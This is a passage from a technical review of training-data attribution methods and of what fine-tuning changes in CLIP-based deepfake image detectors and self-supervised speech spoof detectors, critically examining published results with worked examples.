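Here ∇ℓ(z) is the direction in which the example's loss changes fastest as the weights change. The Hessian H describes how sharply the total training loss curves, and so how far the weights would move if the example were removed. ∇m(x) converts that movement into a change in the output, such as the "fake" score of one clip.

This formula doesn't work directly for a CLIP detector and its pre-training images. Pre-training matched images to captions, and the detector no longer has the parts that do this, so an auditor can't compute ∇ℓ(z) on it. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) derives a version that links pre-training and fine-tuning.

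With a frozen encoder, a pre-training example affects the decision by changing both the features the encoder computes for the clip and the features the classifier learned from. The multi-stage function adds these two effects.

A fine-tuned encoder is harder, because the fine-tuning loss doesn't refer to the pre-trained weights. They are only the starting point, and if the loss had a single minimum, long enough training would reach it from anywhere. In practice, fine-tuning usually ends near where it began. Chen and colleagues represent this by pretending that fine-tuning also penalised distance from the pre-trained weights:

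θ_ft = the θ that minimises L_ft(θ) + (α/2)‖θ − θ_pt‖²

The influence of a pre-training example is then proportional to

∇m(x)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇ℓ_pt(z)

Reading from right to left, the example changes the pre-trained weights, that change carries through fine-tuning, and the result alters the decision.

For example, pre-training might set a model's only weight to the average of 1, 2, 3 and 6, which is 3. Without the 6, the average would be 2. If the fine-tuning loss has a curvature of 3 and α is 1, then 1/(3 + 1), or a quarter, of any change in the pre-trained weight remains after fine-tuning, so removing the 6 lowers the final weight by 0.25. The influence function extrapolates from the slope at the current weights, which gives an estimate of 0.19 for this decrease. With millions of examples, removing one changes the weights less, so this particular error is smaller.

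The choice of α is a bigger problem. With α = 0.1, only about 3% of the change would remain, instead of 25%. The analyst picks α, which the developer never used in training. The scores can help rank pre-training examples against one another, but they can't be used to tell whether pre-training or fine-tuning mattered more.

### How well the estimates work

Chen and colleagues checked the scores on very small networks by removing single pre-training images, repeating both training stages and measuring the real change in test loss. With a frozen encoder, the correlation between estimated and real changes was 0.62 on one image dataset and 0.47 on another. When fine-tuning updated the encoder, the correlation on the first dataset was 0.40, so the scores accounted for about 16% of the variation.

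The practical gain was also small. Deleting the 10% of pre-training images with the most harmful scores raised accuracy on the fine-tuning task from 58.15% to 58.36%, while deleting a random 10% lowered it to 58.08%. Tripling both the fine-tuning examples and the training steps reduced the average influence of pre-training images from 0.22 to 0.15. This finding is more useful to auditors, and it agrees with Wang and Russakovsky, who found that inherited bias decreased as the fine-tuning set grew.

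Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, extended the method to fully fine-tuned language models with up to 3 billion weights. The full Hessian of a model that size is far too large to store, so they approximated it one layer at a time, building each layer's part from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. They also skipped most of the pre-training data, scoring only texts that resemble the question.

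Bao and colleagues checked the assumption that fine-tuning keeps the weights close to those of the base model. In two pairs of models, the distance between the base and fine-tuned weights was at most 8% of the length of the base weights. They then asked a fine-tuned model factual questions and tested whether they could use the scores to find sentences that contained the answers. With suitable settings, the multi-stage scores did better than single-stage influence and simple text matching, but Bao and colleagues call even the best results "far from perfect".

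One of their examples shows how hard the output is to interpret. A model answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The most influential article said that the cookies are not a tradition in China and described a very similar cookie from nineteenth-century Kyoto. The article is on topic but contradicts the answer it supposedly helped to produce. Its relevance is also weak evidence of influence, because the search considered only similar texts. A search limited in the same way could miss the cause of a detector's bias if the responsible images don't look like the misclassified clip.

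The formula is also difficult to apply to CLIP because it assumes that each pre-training example has its own loss, whereas the loss for a CLIP image depends on the other images and captions in its batch. Bao and colleagues also leave layer normalisation out of their calculation, but layer-normalisation weights are the only encoder weights that fine-tuning changed in the best detector of Yermakov and colleagues.

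### The order of training

Influence functions computed from final weights ignore when the model saw an example. Wang, Song and colleagues point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) that two copies of the same example get identical scores even if one came at the start of training and the other at the end. The multi-stage version distinguishes pre-training from fine-tuning but still ignores when the model saw an example within each stage.

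They ask instead what would happen if an example were missing from the particular step t at which the model used it. The estimated change in the loss on a test input x is

η_t ∇ℓ(θ_T, x)ᵀ [(I − η_k H_k) multiplied over all later steps k] ∇ℓ(θ_t, z)

where η is the learning rate and θ_T is the final set of weights. The product in brackets tracks how later training alters the example's effect. In a model with one weight and ηH = 0.1, every later step multiplies the effect by 0.9. About 35% remains after 10 steps and 12% after 20.

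In a language model with 410 million weights, Wang and colleagues found that the influence of training examples was high very early in training, low for a long period, and then rose gradually towards the end, rather than decaying steadily. Later examples on the same subject also weakened the influence of earlier ones. Their method needs gradients recorded during training, so an auditor can't apply it to a finished detector if the developer didn't record them.

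*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) requires less because it works from saved checkpoints without retraining. It measures how much different kinds of data moved a model towards its final weights, and finds that literature mattered more early in pre-training and science and mathematics more later. These results describe the training run as a whole and don't explain individual decisions. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that explanation is the distinctive use of attribution methods, and that the most influential past examples aren't necessarily the best ones to train on next.

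### Working without the pre-training data

An auditor who has CLIP's weights but not its images can complete one row of the four-way table by fine-tuning the real base model on the original fine-tuning data and on a cleaned version of it. In the invented example, the results are 22 points with the original data and 8 with the cleaned data, so cleaning would remove 14 points. The auditor can't attribute all of the remaining 8 to pre-training, because 2 would exist even if the pre-training and fine-tuning data were both clean. Repeating the experiment with a different base model of the same architecture gives a useful comparison, though that model will have its own biases.

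The auditor could also plant a bias by training two copies of CLIP a little further, one on images that link make-up with retouching and one on images that don't, and then applying the developer's fine-tuning recipe to both. Doing this with both clean and biased fine-tuning data would fill all four cells for the planted bias and show whether the recipe erases it. A bias planted briefly and late may be easier to erase than one learned from 400 million image-text pairs, so finding that the recipe erases the planted bias would be less informative than finding that it doesn't.

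Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LEVI*, suggest comparing three models: the fine-tuned one, one with only its last layer trained, and one trained from scratch. They argue that a fine-tuned model can rely on misleading features from both pre-training and fine-tuning, and so do worse on new data than either of the others. They trained language models to predict book ratings and tested them on ratings of other products. The average errors were 2.03 for the fine-tuned model, 1.76 with only the last layer trained and 1.49 from scratch. The fine-tuned model had the lowest error on ordinary book ratings, and the three were nearly equal on more recent ones. If a fine-tuned model does worse than both of the others on new data, this suggests that both stages contributed misleading features, but doesn't identify them. Roh and colleagues left the from-scratch model out of their image experiments because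 large vision transformers train poorly on small datasets, and an auditor of a CLIP detector would have the same problem.

Tests that edit the input need no training data. Following Salman and colleagues and Lubana and colleagues, the auditor can add a suspected cue to genuine clips, remove it, or move it to other clips, and record how the "fake" score changes. These tests also work on a detector accessed through a company's server. If the cue never occurs in the fine-tuning data, and a detector built with the same recipe on a different base model doesn't react to it, the original base model is the likely source.

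The auditor can also study the influence of the fine-tuning examples, which are often available. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) finds that influence scores computed on the original GPT-2 language model were about as useful for choosing fine-tuning examples as scores computed on the fine-tuned version. A public base model might therefore help an auditor who lacks the detector's weights. But both sets of scores were weak predictors of the results of retraining, reaching only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They are more useful for choosing which frames to remove in a retraining experiment than as evidence that a particular frame caused an error.

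## What fine-tuning changes in image detectors built on CLIP

A detector built on CLIP starts with an encoder that already responds to some differences between real and synthetic images. Most of the evidence on what fine-tuning adds comes from detectors of fully generated images, such as those from Stable Diffusion, but the most detailed study also covers altered faces.

### What the frozen encoder already separates

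*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) compared paintings by people with AI-generated ones without training a classifier. It applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the images' embeddings from frozen CLIP. The two groups largely separated along the first two directions with different collections, image generators and versions of CLIP, and also after conversion to greyscale, heavy downsampling and cropping.

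The cause of the separation is only partly known. Simple image statistics and descriptions of local edges explained little of it. A method that records texture at several scales explained the most but still left much unexplained. Asperti also altered generated images to push them along the first direction. One image moved from 0.03 to 0.43 with no pixel changed by more than 5% of the brightness range, and people could hardly see the difference. CLIP therefore responds to fine structure that captions never mention. Some of this structure may come from cameras or scanners rather than from AI, since the human paintings were photographed or scanned and the generated ones were not.

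In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) looked for cues in photographs that people can name. They matched each real photograph with images that recent generators had made from its description, so that subject matter would reveal little about which images were real. They trained linear classifiers on frozen CLIP features and compared the classifiers' scores with 168 cues described in words. Images with higher "synthetic" scores tended to look cleaner, more carefully composed and more polished, while those with lower scores showed the messier conditions of ordinary photography. These are correlations spread over many overlapping cues, but they suggest that a professionally lit studio portrait could be wrongly flagged as synthetic even when the encoder has not been fine-tuned.

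The cues also differed strongly between training sets. Willi and colleagues measured average precision, which is 1 when every synthetic image scores higher than every real one. It was 0.92 on the matched photographs, but only 0.42 when classifiers trained on recent diffusion models were tested on images mostly from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator. Random scores would get about 0.5 on that test set, so some of the learned cues probably gave real photographs higher scores than synthetic images. One possible reason is that an older generator's blurred and distorted pictures look less polished than real photographs. The encoder was the same in both cases, so the labelled images determined how the classifier used it.

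### Early gains and later losses

Fine-tuning the encoder lets it learn new cues, but these may be specific to one generator. In *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images*, Niu, Chen and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on eight generators during training. Average accuracy peaked within the first 1,000 steps, then fluctuated and declined, while accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4 kept rising. The accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen encoder stayed stable throughout.

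They attribute the decline to marks that only the training generator leaves. To counter this, they divide each training image into patches, rank the patches by how much neighbouring pixels differ, and mask the most textured ones, where they expect such marks to be. The detector is given whole images at test time. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ADM (unseen) | BigGAN (unseen) | Average of eight |
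|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder with linear classifier | 96.4 | 71.9 | 90.5 | 88.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0 | 68.0 | 67.1 | 85.8 |
| Fine-tuning with masking | 99.8 | 91.5 | 99.0 | 98.2 |

The first two averages are too close to rank the methods. Niu and colleagues took the figures for the frozen encoder from an earlier paper. Shuai and colleagues list the same detector at 79.4 on the same benchmark, which would put it behind ordinary fine-tuning. The decline during training is better evidence because it comes from comparing successive states of one model.

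Fine-tuning on all eight generators produced an encoder that separated real images from every kind of fake. The performance losses on unseen generators therefore depend on what the fine-tuning data contains, as in the bias-transfer experiments, where a cue survived if training on the new data never penalised it. An auditor who has saved checkpoints should test several of them on unfamiliar fakes, because the last one may not be the best. An auditor without checkpoints can get a rough substitute by scaling down the fine-tuning component, as in the TuCo experiments.

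Other set-ups show large gains over the frozen encoder. Yermakov and colleagues achieved a large gain by training only the layer normalisations. C2P-CLIP trains LoRA adapters to match images with captions that include a word for real or fake. It scores 93.8% on UniversalFakeDetect, compared with 81.4% for the frozen encoder and 76.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. This benchmark has 19 test sets, and detectors tested on it are usually trained with images from a single GAN.

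A score like this can also come from parts added around the encoder. *RAVID* (Keita, Bougueffa Eutamene and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned CLIP in much the same way as C2P-CLIP, then used it to retrieve similar labelled images, and a vision-language model gave the verdict. The system reached 93.85%, so retrieval seems to have added almost nothing on clean images. On blurred or compressed images, it scored 80.27%, against 63.44% for C2P-CLIP. An auditor would probably be wrong to credit the whole system's robustness to the fine-tuned encoder.

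### Lost features or a misplaced threshold

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *DGS-Net* that detectors lose accuracy on new generators because fine-tuning damages useful pre-trained features, an effect they call catastrophic forgetting. They trained CLIP with either ordinary LoRA or their own method, DGS-Net, then froze each encoder and trained a new linear classifier on it. The table gives results on two benchmarks, in per cent.

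| Benchmark and measure | Original CLIP | CLIP with LoRA | DGS-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGCDetectBench, accuracy | 72.7 | 82.4 | 93.3 |
| AIGCDetectBench, average precision | 91.9 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| AIGIBench, accuracy | 71.5 | 52.4 | 76.7 |
| AIGIBench, average precision | 75.7 | 85.6 | 85.4 |

The fall from 71.5 to 52.4, which Yan and colleagues cite as evidence of lost transferability, came mainly from the threshold between "real" and "fake". The classifier had learned that threshold from other generators. Average precision on the same images rose from 75.7 to 85.6, slightly above the figure for DGS-Net, so the LoRA features ranked fakes above real images better than the original features did.

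AIGIBench's averaging makes the fall look worse. The benchmark has 25 groups of fakes and one group of real images, all weighted equally, so a detector that called every image fake would score 96%. The average of 52.4 therefore mostly measures how many fakes the detector caught. A threshold that makes the detector call fewer images fake lowers this average, even if the detector gets better at ranking fakes above real images.

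In *When Semantics Regulate*, Chu, You and colleagues (2025) describe the same pattern as a general problem, with accuracy falling sharply on unfamiliar data while average precision stays surprisingly high. Before concluding that fine-tuning has erased features, an auditor should reset the threshold on a small sample of the new data and measure accuracy again, because if it recovers, the features are still there.

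### The semantic fallback hypothesis

Shuai and colleagues propose a different explanation for errors on unfamiliar fakes. They argue that fine-tuning largely preserves the way CLIP organises images by content, and that the detector falls back on content features such as a person's identity when traces of manipulation are weak or new. They call this semantic fallback.

Their first measure is the identity similarity gap:

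ΔS = average cosine similarity between images of the same person − average cosine similarity between images of different people

If the two averages are 0.80 and 0.47, the gap is 0.33. A detector that organised faces only by signs of manipulation would have a gap near zero. Shuai and colleagues measured it on the classification token of frozen CLIP and of a copy that they had fully fine-tuned on FaceForensics++. These are the results at the final layer:

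| Dataset | Frozen CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ (used for training) | 0.333 | 0.317 | −0.016 |
| Celeb-DF v2 (unseen) | 0.385 | 0.398 | +0.013 |
| DeepFake Detection Challenge (unseen) | 0.392 | 0.413 | +0.021 |

The table strongly supports the claim that the organisation by identity persists after fine-tuning, which changed the gap by about 5% at most. A low learning rate may be part of the reason. Shuai and colleagues train their own detector's encoder at a rate of only 10⁻⁶, and if they used the same rate here, the weights probably stayed close to CLIP's.

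The study also concludes that fallback is stronger on unseen data, but the evidence for this is weaker. After fine-tuning, the gap was 0.096 larger on the Challenge data than on FaceForensics++. Frozen CLIP already had a difference of 0.059, so more than half of it existed before fine-tuning. At layers 8 and 12, fine-tuning lowered the gap on all three datasets. The increases at the final layer are small, and the study does not report how much results vary across repeated training runs. Frames of the same person also often come from the same video, so the gap may partly measure shared lighting and background.

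To study single images, Shuai and colleagues define semantic subspace occupancy. They average frozen CLIP's final-layer vectors for each person in the FaceForensics++ training set and find the K perpendicular directions along which these averages differ most. With those directions as the columns of a matrix U, the occupancy of an activation f is

r = ‖UUᵀf‖² / ‖f‖²

Occupancy is the share of the activation's squared length that lies in the identity directions. For example, if the activation f is (3, 4) and the first axis is the only identity direction, then UUᵀf is (3, 0) and the occupancy is 9/25, or 0.36.

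On all three datasets, images that the fine-tuned detector misclassified had a higher average occupancy than those it classified correctly. Shuai and colleagues take this as a sign that identity features interfere with detection. But occupancy is a ratio, so it also rises when the rest of the activation shrinks. Suppose the second axis holds the traces of manipulation, and a better fake leaves fewer of them, giving f = (3, 2). The occupancy is now 9/13, or 0.69, although the identity part hasn't changed. The detector may well misclassify this image, but the cause would be weak evidence of manipulation rather than interference from identity features. Reporting the lengths of the two parts separately would help distinguish these explanations.

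### Testing the causal claim

To test whether identity features cause errors, Shuai and colleagues subtracted part of the identity component from each feature vector:

f(λ) = f − λUUᵀf

They then trained a linear classifier on FaceForensics++ for two epochs and tested it on all three datasets.

| Strength of removal, λ | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF v2 | DeepFake Detection Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
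| 0 (nothing removed) | 84.8 | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| 0.2 | 85.3 | 67.4 | 67.0 |
| 0.4 | 84.2 | 66.9 | 66.5 |
| 0.6 | 85.3 | 66.8 | 65.8 |
| 0.8 | 85.1 | 67.8 | 66.2 |

Every score on the unseen datasets is higher with some subtraction than with none, and Shuai and colleagues call this intervention-based evidence that identity features interfere with detection. The largest gains are 1.4 points on Celeb-DF v2 and 1.3 on the Challenge data. The gains don't grow steadily with λ, and scores also rise and fall by up to 1.1 points on FaceForensics++, where no benefit was expected. Without repeated runs, it is hard to say how much of the improvement is noise.

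The experiment also used frozen CLIP features. Semantic fallback is supposed to happen in a fine-tuned detector, and fine-tuning may have changed how the encoder uses identity directions. A small benefit for a classifier on the frozen encoder therefore doesn't show that the same directions cause the fine-tuned detector's mistakes.

Another problem is that a linear classifier can undo the subtraction at every tested value of λ, because none of them removes the identity component completely. For example, if the first entry of the vector (3, 4) is the identity component, λ = 0.8 changes the vector to (0.6, 4). A classifier with weights of 1 and 1 would have scored the original vector 7, and raising the first weight to 5 gives the new vector the same score, 5 × 0.6 + 4 = 7. Partial subtraction therefore only makes the identity directions slower to learn in two epochs of training. With λ = 1,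 the classifier could not use them at all.

Shuai and colleagues add a theoretical argument that there is a best strength of suppression:

λ* = Γ_sem / (Γ_sem + Γ_share + Γ_mis)

Γ_sem measures the error from keeping misleading content features, Γ_share the error from removing features that carry both content and signs of manipulation, and Γ_mis the error from estimating the content directions wrongly. With values of 3, 1 and 1, the best suppression strength λ would be 0.6. The formula follows from the paper's assumption that the detector's error depends on λ through a sum of squares. It explains why moderate suppression could be best, but nobody has measured the three quantities in a detector.

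### Geometric Semantic Decoupling

The later experiments in the same study do train the encoder. Shuai and colleagues' method, Geometric Semantic Decoupling, runs a frozen copy of CLIP alongside the encoder that it fine-tunes. In each of the last four layers:

1. It applies singular value decomposition to the patch vectors of the frozen copy and keeps the 64 leading directions.
2. It measures the occupancy r of the trainable encoder's activations in those directions.
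3. It sets the strength λ = λ_max σ(ar + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a and b are learned separately for each layer.
4. It subtracts λ times the component in those directions.

Training starts with a = 2, b = 1 and λ_max = 1. With these values and an occupancy of 0.36, λ would be about 0.85, and the vector (3, 4) would become about (0.5, 4).

On five test sets, the method raised CLIP's average video-level area under the ROC curve from 88.8 to 94.4. It also improved two other image encoders, BLIP by 3.9 points and SigLIP by about 4.7. These gains are much larger than those from the removal experiment. They are good evidence that the method is useful in practice, but weaker evidence about why it works.

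One reason is that average accuracy changed by only about one point with the strength of suppression. It was 83.0% at λ = 0.05, which leaves 95% of the component in place, 83.9% at λ = 0.8, and 84.2% with the adaptive strength. The comparison has no run with λ = 0. Either a 5% subtraction already brings most of the benefit, which would be surprising, or much of the 5.6-point gain comes from another difference between the two detectors. Only a run with λ = 0 would settle this cleanly, because the 5.6-point gain is in area under the curve and can't be compared directly with a change in accuracy.

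The number of directions hardly mattered either. Keeping one direction per layer gave an average frame-level area of 91.4, and keeping 64 gave 91.7. The decomposition selects the directions in which the patch vectors are largest, without reference to identity or any other content. The published formula doesn't subtract an average first, so the leading direction may consist mainly of what all patches have in common. Shuai and colleagues didn't compare suppressing these directions with suppressing others of similar size.

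Suppression worked much worse in the first four layers than in the last four, and the learned strengths increased with depth. This fits the idea that deep layers contain more content and shallow layers more fine texture. But the study doesn't report the identity similarity gap or the occupancy for the improved detector. Its two-dimensional plots show clusters of the same person loosening, mostly among the fakes, while real faces stay relatively grouped by identity. The later experiments therefore show that the method improves detection, but they don't supply the evidence missing from the causal argument.

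Auditors should also check how such a detector runs once deployed. By default, it estimates the content directions from a whole batch of images at once, which makes this step about 15 times faster but means that an image's score can depend on the other images in the batch. Handling each image separately barely changes average accuracy (85.6% instead of 85.9%), but it might change a borderline verdict. If someone may dispute a verdict, the auditor should ask for the per-image mode or a fixed set of reference images.

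### Preserve, suppress or sort

Other researchers draw the opposite lesson from CLIP's strong content features. In *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), Yan, Wang and colleagues presented Effort, a method that preserves what pre-training made dominant. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning overfits to the few, monotonous kinds of fake in the training set, and that because fakes derive from real images, a detector should learn them as departures from a well-preserved representation of real images.

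*Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* introduces Effort, a method that splits each pre-trained weight matrix W into W_r, the part with the largest singular values, and a small remainder. Effort freezes W_r and trains only the remainder, with a constraint that keeps the singular directions perpendicular. The detector can then learn about fakes in directions that pre-training hardly used.

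Shuai and colleagues report that their method scores higher than Effort on five face datasets (94.5 against 91.8), on six face-swapping methods (97.8 against 94.8), and on the eight-generator benchmark of generated images (93.8% against 90.1% accuracy). However, they took the scores for competing methods partly from publications and partly from released or reproduced models, so the training conditions were not identical.

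The two methods contradict each other less than their arguments suggest, because "dominant" means different things in them. Effort ranks directions by how strongly a weight matrix amplifies them, and Geometric Semantic Decoupling ranks them by how large they are in the activations. Take

W = [10 0; 0 1]

and an input of (0.01, 5). The output is (0.1, 5). The first direction dominates the weights and the second dominates the activation. A developer could freeze the dominant weights and still suppress the dominant activations.

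SemAnti, a method by Chu and colleagues, already combines the two ideas. It freezes CLIP's deep layers to preserve how they organise images by content, but it also cuts the training images into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the scene and leaves fine texture intact. With a smaller CLIP model, shuffling raised accuracy on unfamiliar generators from 68% to 84% when the researchers trained only deep layers, and from 67% to 75% when they trained only shallow or middle ones. These results support shuffling but give little reason to freeze the deep layers, since shuffling helped most when those layers were trained. Chu and colleagues also attribute the benefit to CLIP's pre-training, because four other detectors got worse with shuffled images. But two of these, AIDE and FatFormer, also use CLIP, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

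DGS-Net tries to separate useful content from harmful content. Its designers first tested how well content alone distinguishes real images from fake ones. They had another model caption each image, then trained a classifier only on CLIP's embeddings of the captions. The classifier was right about 60% of the time. Real and fake training images therefore differ in subject matter, and a detector can use this difference as a shortcut. An auditor can easily repeat the test on any fine-tuning set of generated images.

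During training, DGS-Net uses the caption classifier to decide which changes to avoid. It computes the gradient of the caption classifier's loss with respect to each entry of the text embedding and keeps only the positive entries, which it calls the harmful direction. It then removes this direction from the gradient that updates the image encoder:

g̃ = (I − ĝĝᵀ) g_task

Here ĝ is the harmful direction scaled to length 1. If the caption gradient is (3, −1) and the image gradient is (2, 1), the harmful direction is (1, 0) and the update becomes (0, 1). A second term, from a frozen copy of the image encoder, encourages changes that would have helped the original CLIP features.

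The sorting rule is hard to justify as an explanation because it depends on the signs of CLIP's coordinates. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate in both the features and the classifiers that use them changes no prediction. But the caption gradient becomes (3, 1), so both entries now count as harmful, and the update is (0.5, 1.5) instead of (0, 1) once converted back to the original coordinates. As with the latents of a LoRA adapter, two descriptions of the same model lead to different conclusions about which directions matter.

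DGS-Net still performs well. LoRA without either of DGS-Net's two components scored 52.4% on AIGIBench. The alignment term alone added 5.6 points, and removing harmful directions alone added 9.3. Together they added 29.2, so most of the gain needs both. The comparison with rival methods is the fairest available because those methods were retrained on the same 144,000 images. They include Effort and NS-Net, which removes content features much as Geometric Semantic Decoupling does.

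The table separates errors on real images from errors on fakes because the published averages give real images so little weight. The third column averages the published results over the 25 groups of fakes, and the last column is the mean of the two columns before it.

| Detector | Treatment of pre-trained features | Fakes caught | Real images correct | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP with linear classifier | Unchanged | 71.5 | 73.3 | 72.4 |
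| Effort | Preserves the dominant weights | 57.1 | 96.9 | 77.0 |
| NS-Net | Removes content features | 66.6 | 88.3 | 77.4 |
| DGS-Net | Sorts by gradient | 81.5 | 83.0 | 82.2 |

Effort's published average of 58.7% is far below the frozen encoder's 71.5%, but Effort scores higher when real and fake images are weighted equally. The preserving and removing approaches then score almost the same. DGS-Net has the highest mean, but it calls 17% of real images fake, compared with 3% for Effort. That difference would matter more than the mean to someone wrongly accused of publishing a deepfake. Much of the variation may again come from the thresholds. On AIGCDetectBench, accuracies ranged from 88.1% for Effort to 97.6% for DGS-Net, but their average precisions, which don't depend on a threshold, were 99.0 and 99.8.

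### An experiment that could decide

None of these comparisons changes only the treatment of the pre-trained features. A decisive experiment would use one version of CLIP, one training set and one recipe, and repeat each of the following with several random seeds:

- ordinary fine-tuning
- fine-tuning with the dominant weights frozen
- fine-tuning with identity directions removed from the activations
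- fine-tuning with both measures
- fine-tuning with other directions removed, which don't distinguish between people but make up as large a part of the activations.

The last version is the control. Random directions wouldn't work as a control, because a random direction in a space of 1,024 dimensions usually contains so little of an activation that removing it changes almost nothing. Removal has to be complete (λ = 1) so that later weights can't undo it. The researchers should set each threshold on separate data and report errors on real and fake images separately.

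The experiment should also remove the identity directions in the same way from the finished detector of the first version, retraining only its classifier. If this improves results on unfamiliar fakes by clearly more than the control does, and mainly corrects images where the identity part of the activation was large, then semantic fallback is a real cause of errors. If results get worse, the detector was using those directions for something useful, which would favour preserving them. If the control helps just as much, the benefit comes from restricting the detector in general and has little to do with identity.

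## What is known about speech detectors and text safety classifiers

Developers of speech detectors, like those of CLIP detectors, have to choose between freezing the encoder and fine-tuning it. Many speech researchers freeze it, so their studies show what pre-training provides but not what fine-tuning changes.

### From a recording to a score

The usual encoders are XLS-R, the earlier multilingual model XLSR-53, and Microsoft's WavLM, whose pre-training also included recordings in which noise or other voices overlapped the main speaker. Each encoder turns a recording into one vector roughly every 20 milliseconds and passes these vectors through a transformer. A smaller network, the back-end, then combines the resulting vectors over time into one score. A common back-end is AASIST, which relates different moments and frequencies to one another.

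Speech researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better. Because researchers set this threshold separately for each test set, the EER doesn't show how a detector performs at the threshold its developer has chosen.

Most of the training data come from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges. The 2019 dataset uses older synthesis methods and very uniform recordings. ASVspoof 5 uses crowdsourced speech, newer synthesis methods and adversarial attacks (fakes altered to get past detectors).

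### Why some teams freeze the encoder

The main argument for freezing the encoder is that fine-tuning on one small dataset overfits it to that dataset. *Towards Scalable AASIST* (Viakhirev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) reports strong support for this argument. On ASVspoof 5, the paper's detector had an equal error rate of 8.76% with a frozen XLS-R and 21.67% with a fine-tuned one.

In *Characterizing Frozen SSL Encoders and Backends for Cross-Domain Speech Deepfake Detection*, Hurt, O'Donnell and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with XLSR-53. They trained each system three times on ASVspoof 2019. The table gives average EERs in per cent. In-the-Wild is a collection of real and fake recordings of celebrities and politicians.

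| Encoder and back-end | ASVspoof 2019 | 2021, telephone | 2021, compressed | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLSR-53 frozen, AASIST | 15.1 | 26.1 | 29.0 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| XLSR-53 fine-tuned, AASIST | 2.5 | 11.8 | 6.3 | 24.4 | 27.8 |
| XEUS frozen, MHFA | 2.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 34.0 | 16.7 |

Fine-tuning XLSR-53 lowered the error on all five test sets, including those least like the training data. XEUS, an encoder pre-trained on over a million hours of speech in 4,057 languages, did better on three of them without any fine-tuning. But the two systems also differ in their base model and back-end, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

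The training recipe may explain much of the disagreement. Viakhirev and colleagues report a single learning rate, 10⁻⁴. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned WavLM at 10⁻⁶ and got EERs between 3.98% and 5.26% on ASVspoof 5. *Evidence Subspace Projection* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) got 5.69% on the same dataset with a fine-tuned XLS-R. Fine-tuning on this dataset therefore doesn't have to ruin the encoder.

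A poor result with a frozen encoder can be misleading too. When Hurt and colleagues combined frozen XLSR-53 with the MHFA back-end, three training runs gave EERs of 10.4%, 14.0% and 41.0% on ASVspoof 2019. The runs differed only in the random starting values of the parts outside the encoder. An auditor who uses a frozen encoder as a baseline should therefore train the classifier several times before concluding that the encoder's features contain little evidence.

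Some teams freeze the encoder to study pre-training. Hurt and colleagues did so because any adaptation would mix the effects of pre-training with those of the new dataset. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) makes the stronger claim that frozen encoders generalise better because they haven't been adapted to particular attacks. However, the early demonstration it cites used a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0.

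### Layers and acoustic properties in frozen WavLM

Mallat, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection*, looked for the layers of a frozen WavLM Base encoder that contain the most evidence of synthesis. For each recording and each of 13 layers, numbered 0 to 12, they took the mean and standard deviation of the activations over time, which gave 1,536 numbers. They trained a linear probe for each layer on ASVspoof 5. The probe on layer 11 did best, with an EER of 3.33% on the development set and 6.07% on the evaluation set, where all the attacks were new.

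They also measured how closely each layer's activations tracked 17 acoustic properties, using canonical correlation analysis. This method looks for the weighted sums of two sets of measurements that correlate most strongly. Most properties peaked around layer 7, where the correlation for the spectral centroid, a measure of how bright a sound is, reached 0.96. Three measures of voice quality kept rising up to the last layer:

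| Property | Layer 0 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter (small variations in the length of vocal-fold cycles) | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Shimmer (small variations in their loudness) | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | 0.55 | 0.94 |

Speech synthesis often distorts these three properties, so Mallat and colleagues suggest that the properties help the late layers detect fakes. That is plausible, but a correlation doesn't show that the probes use voice quality. Layer 12 tracks all three properties best, yet has a higher EER than layer 11, at 7.3%. Removing the voice-quality directions from the activations and retraining the probes would be a more direct test.

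Mallat and colleagues then trained a probe on every possible combination of layers, 8,191 in all. They highlight a set of five layers that did better than all thirteen together:

| Layers | Development EER | Evaluation EER |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 2.06% | 6.1% |
| 6, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 2.02% | 7.25% |
| All thirteen | 4.59% | 8.08% |
| 11 alone | 3.33% | 6.07% |

Five layers beat thirteen, but layer 11 alone does just as well as the highlighted five. The researchers say they selected combinations using only the development set. By that rule they should have picked the second row, which has the lowest development error and an evaluation error of 7.25%. *Which Layer to Trust?* (Hurt and Yang, 2026) found a larger problem of this kind with fake singing. In XEUS, the layer that looked best in development had a test EER 2.3 points higher than the best layer. In XLS-R, the difference was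 4.1 points.

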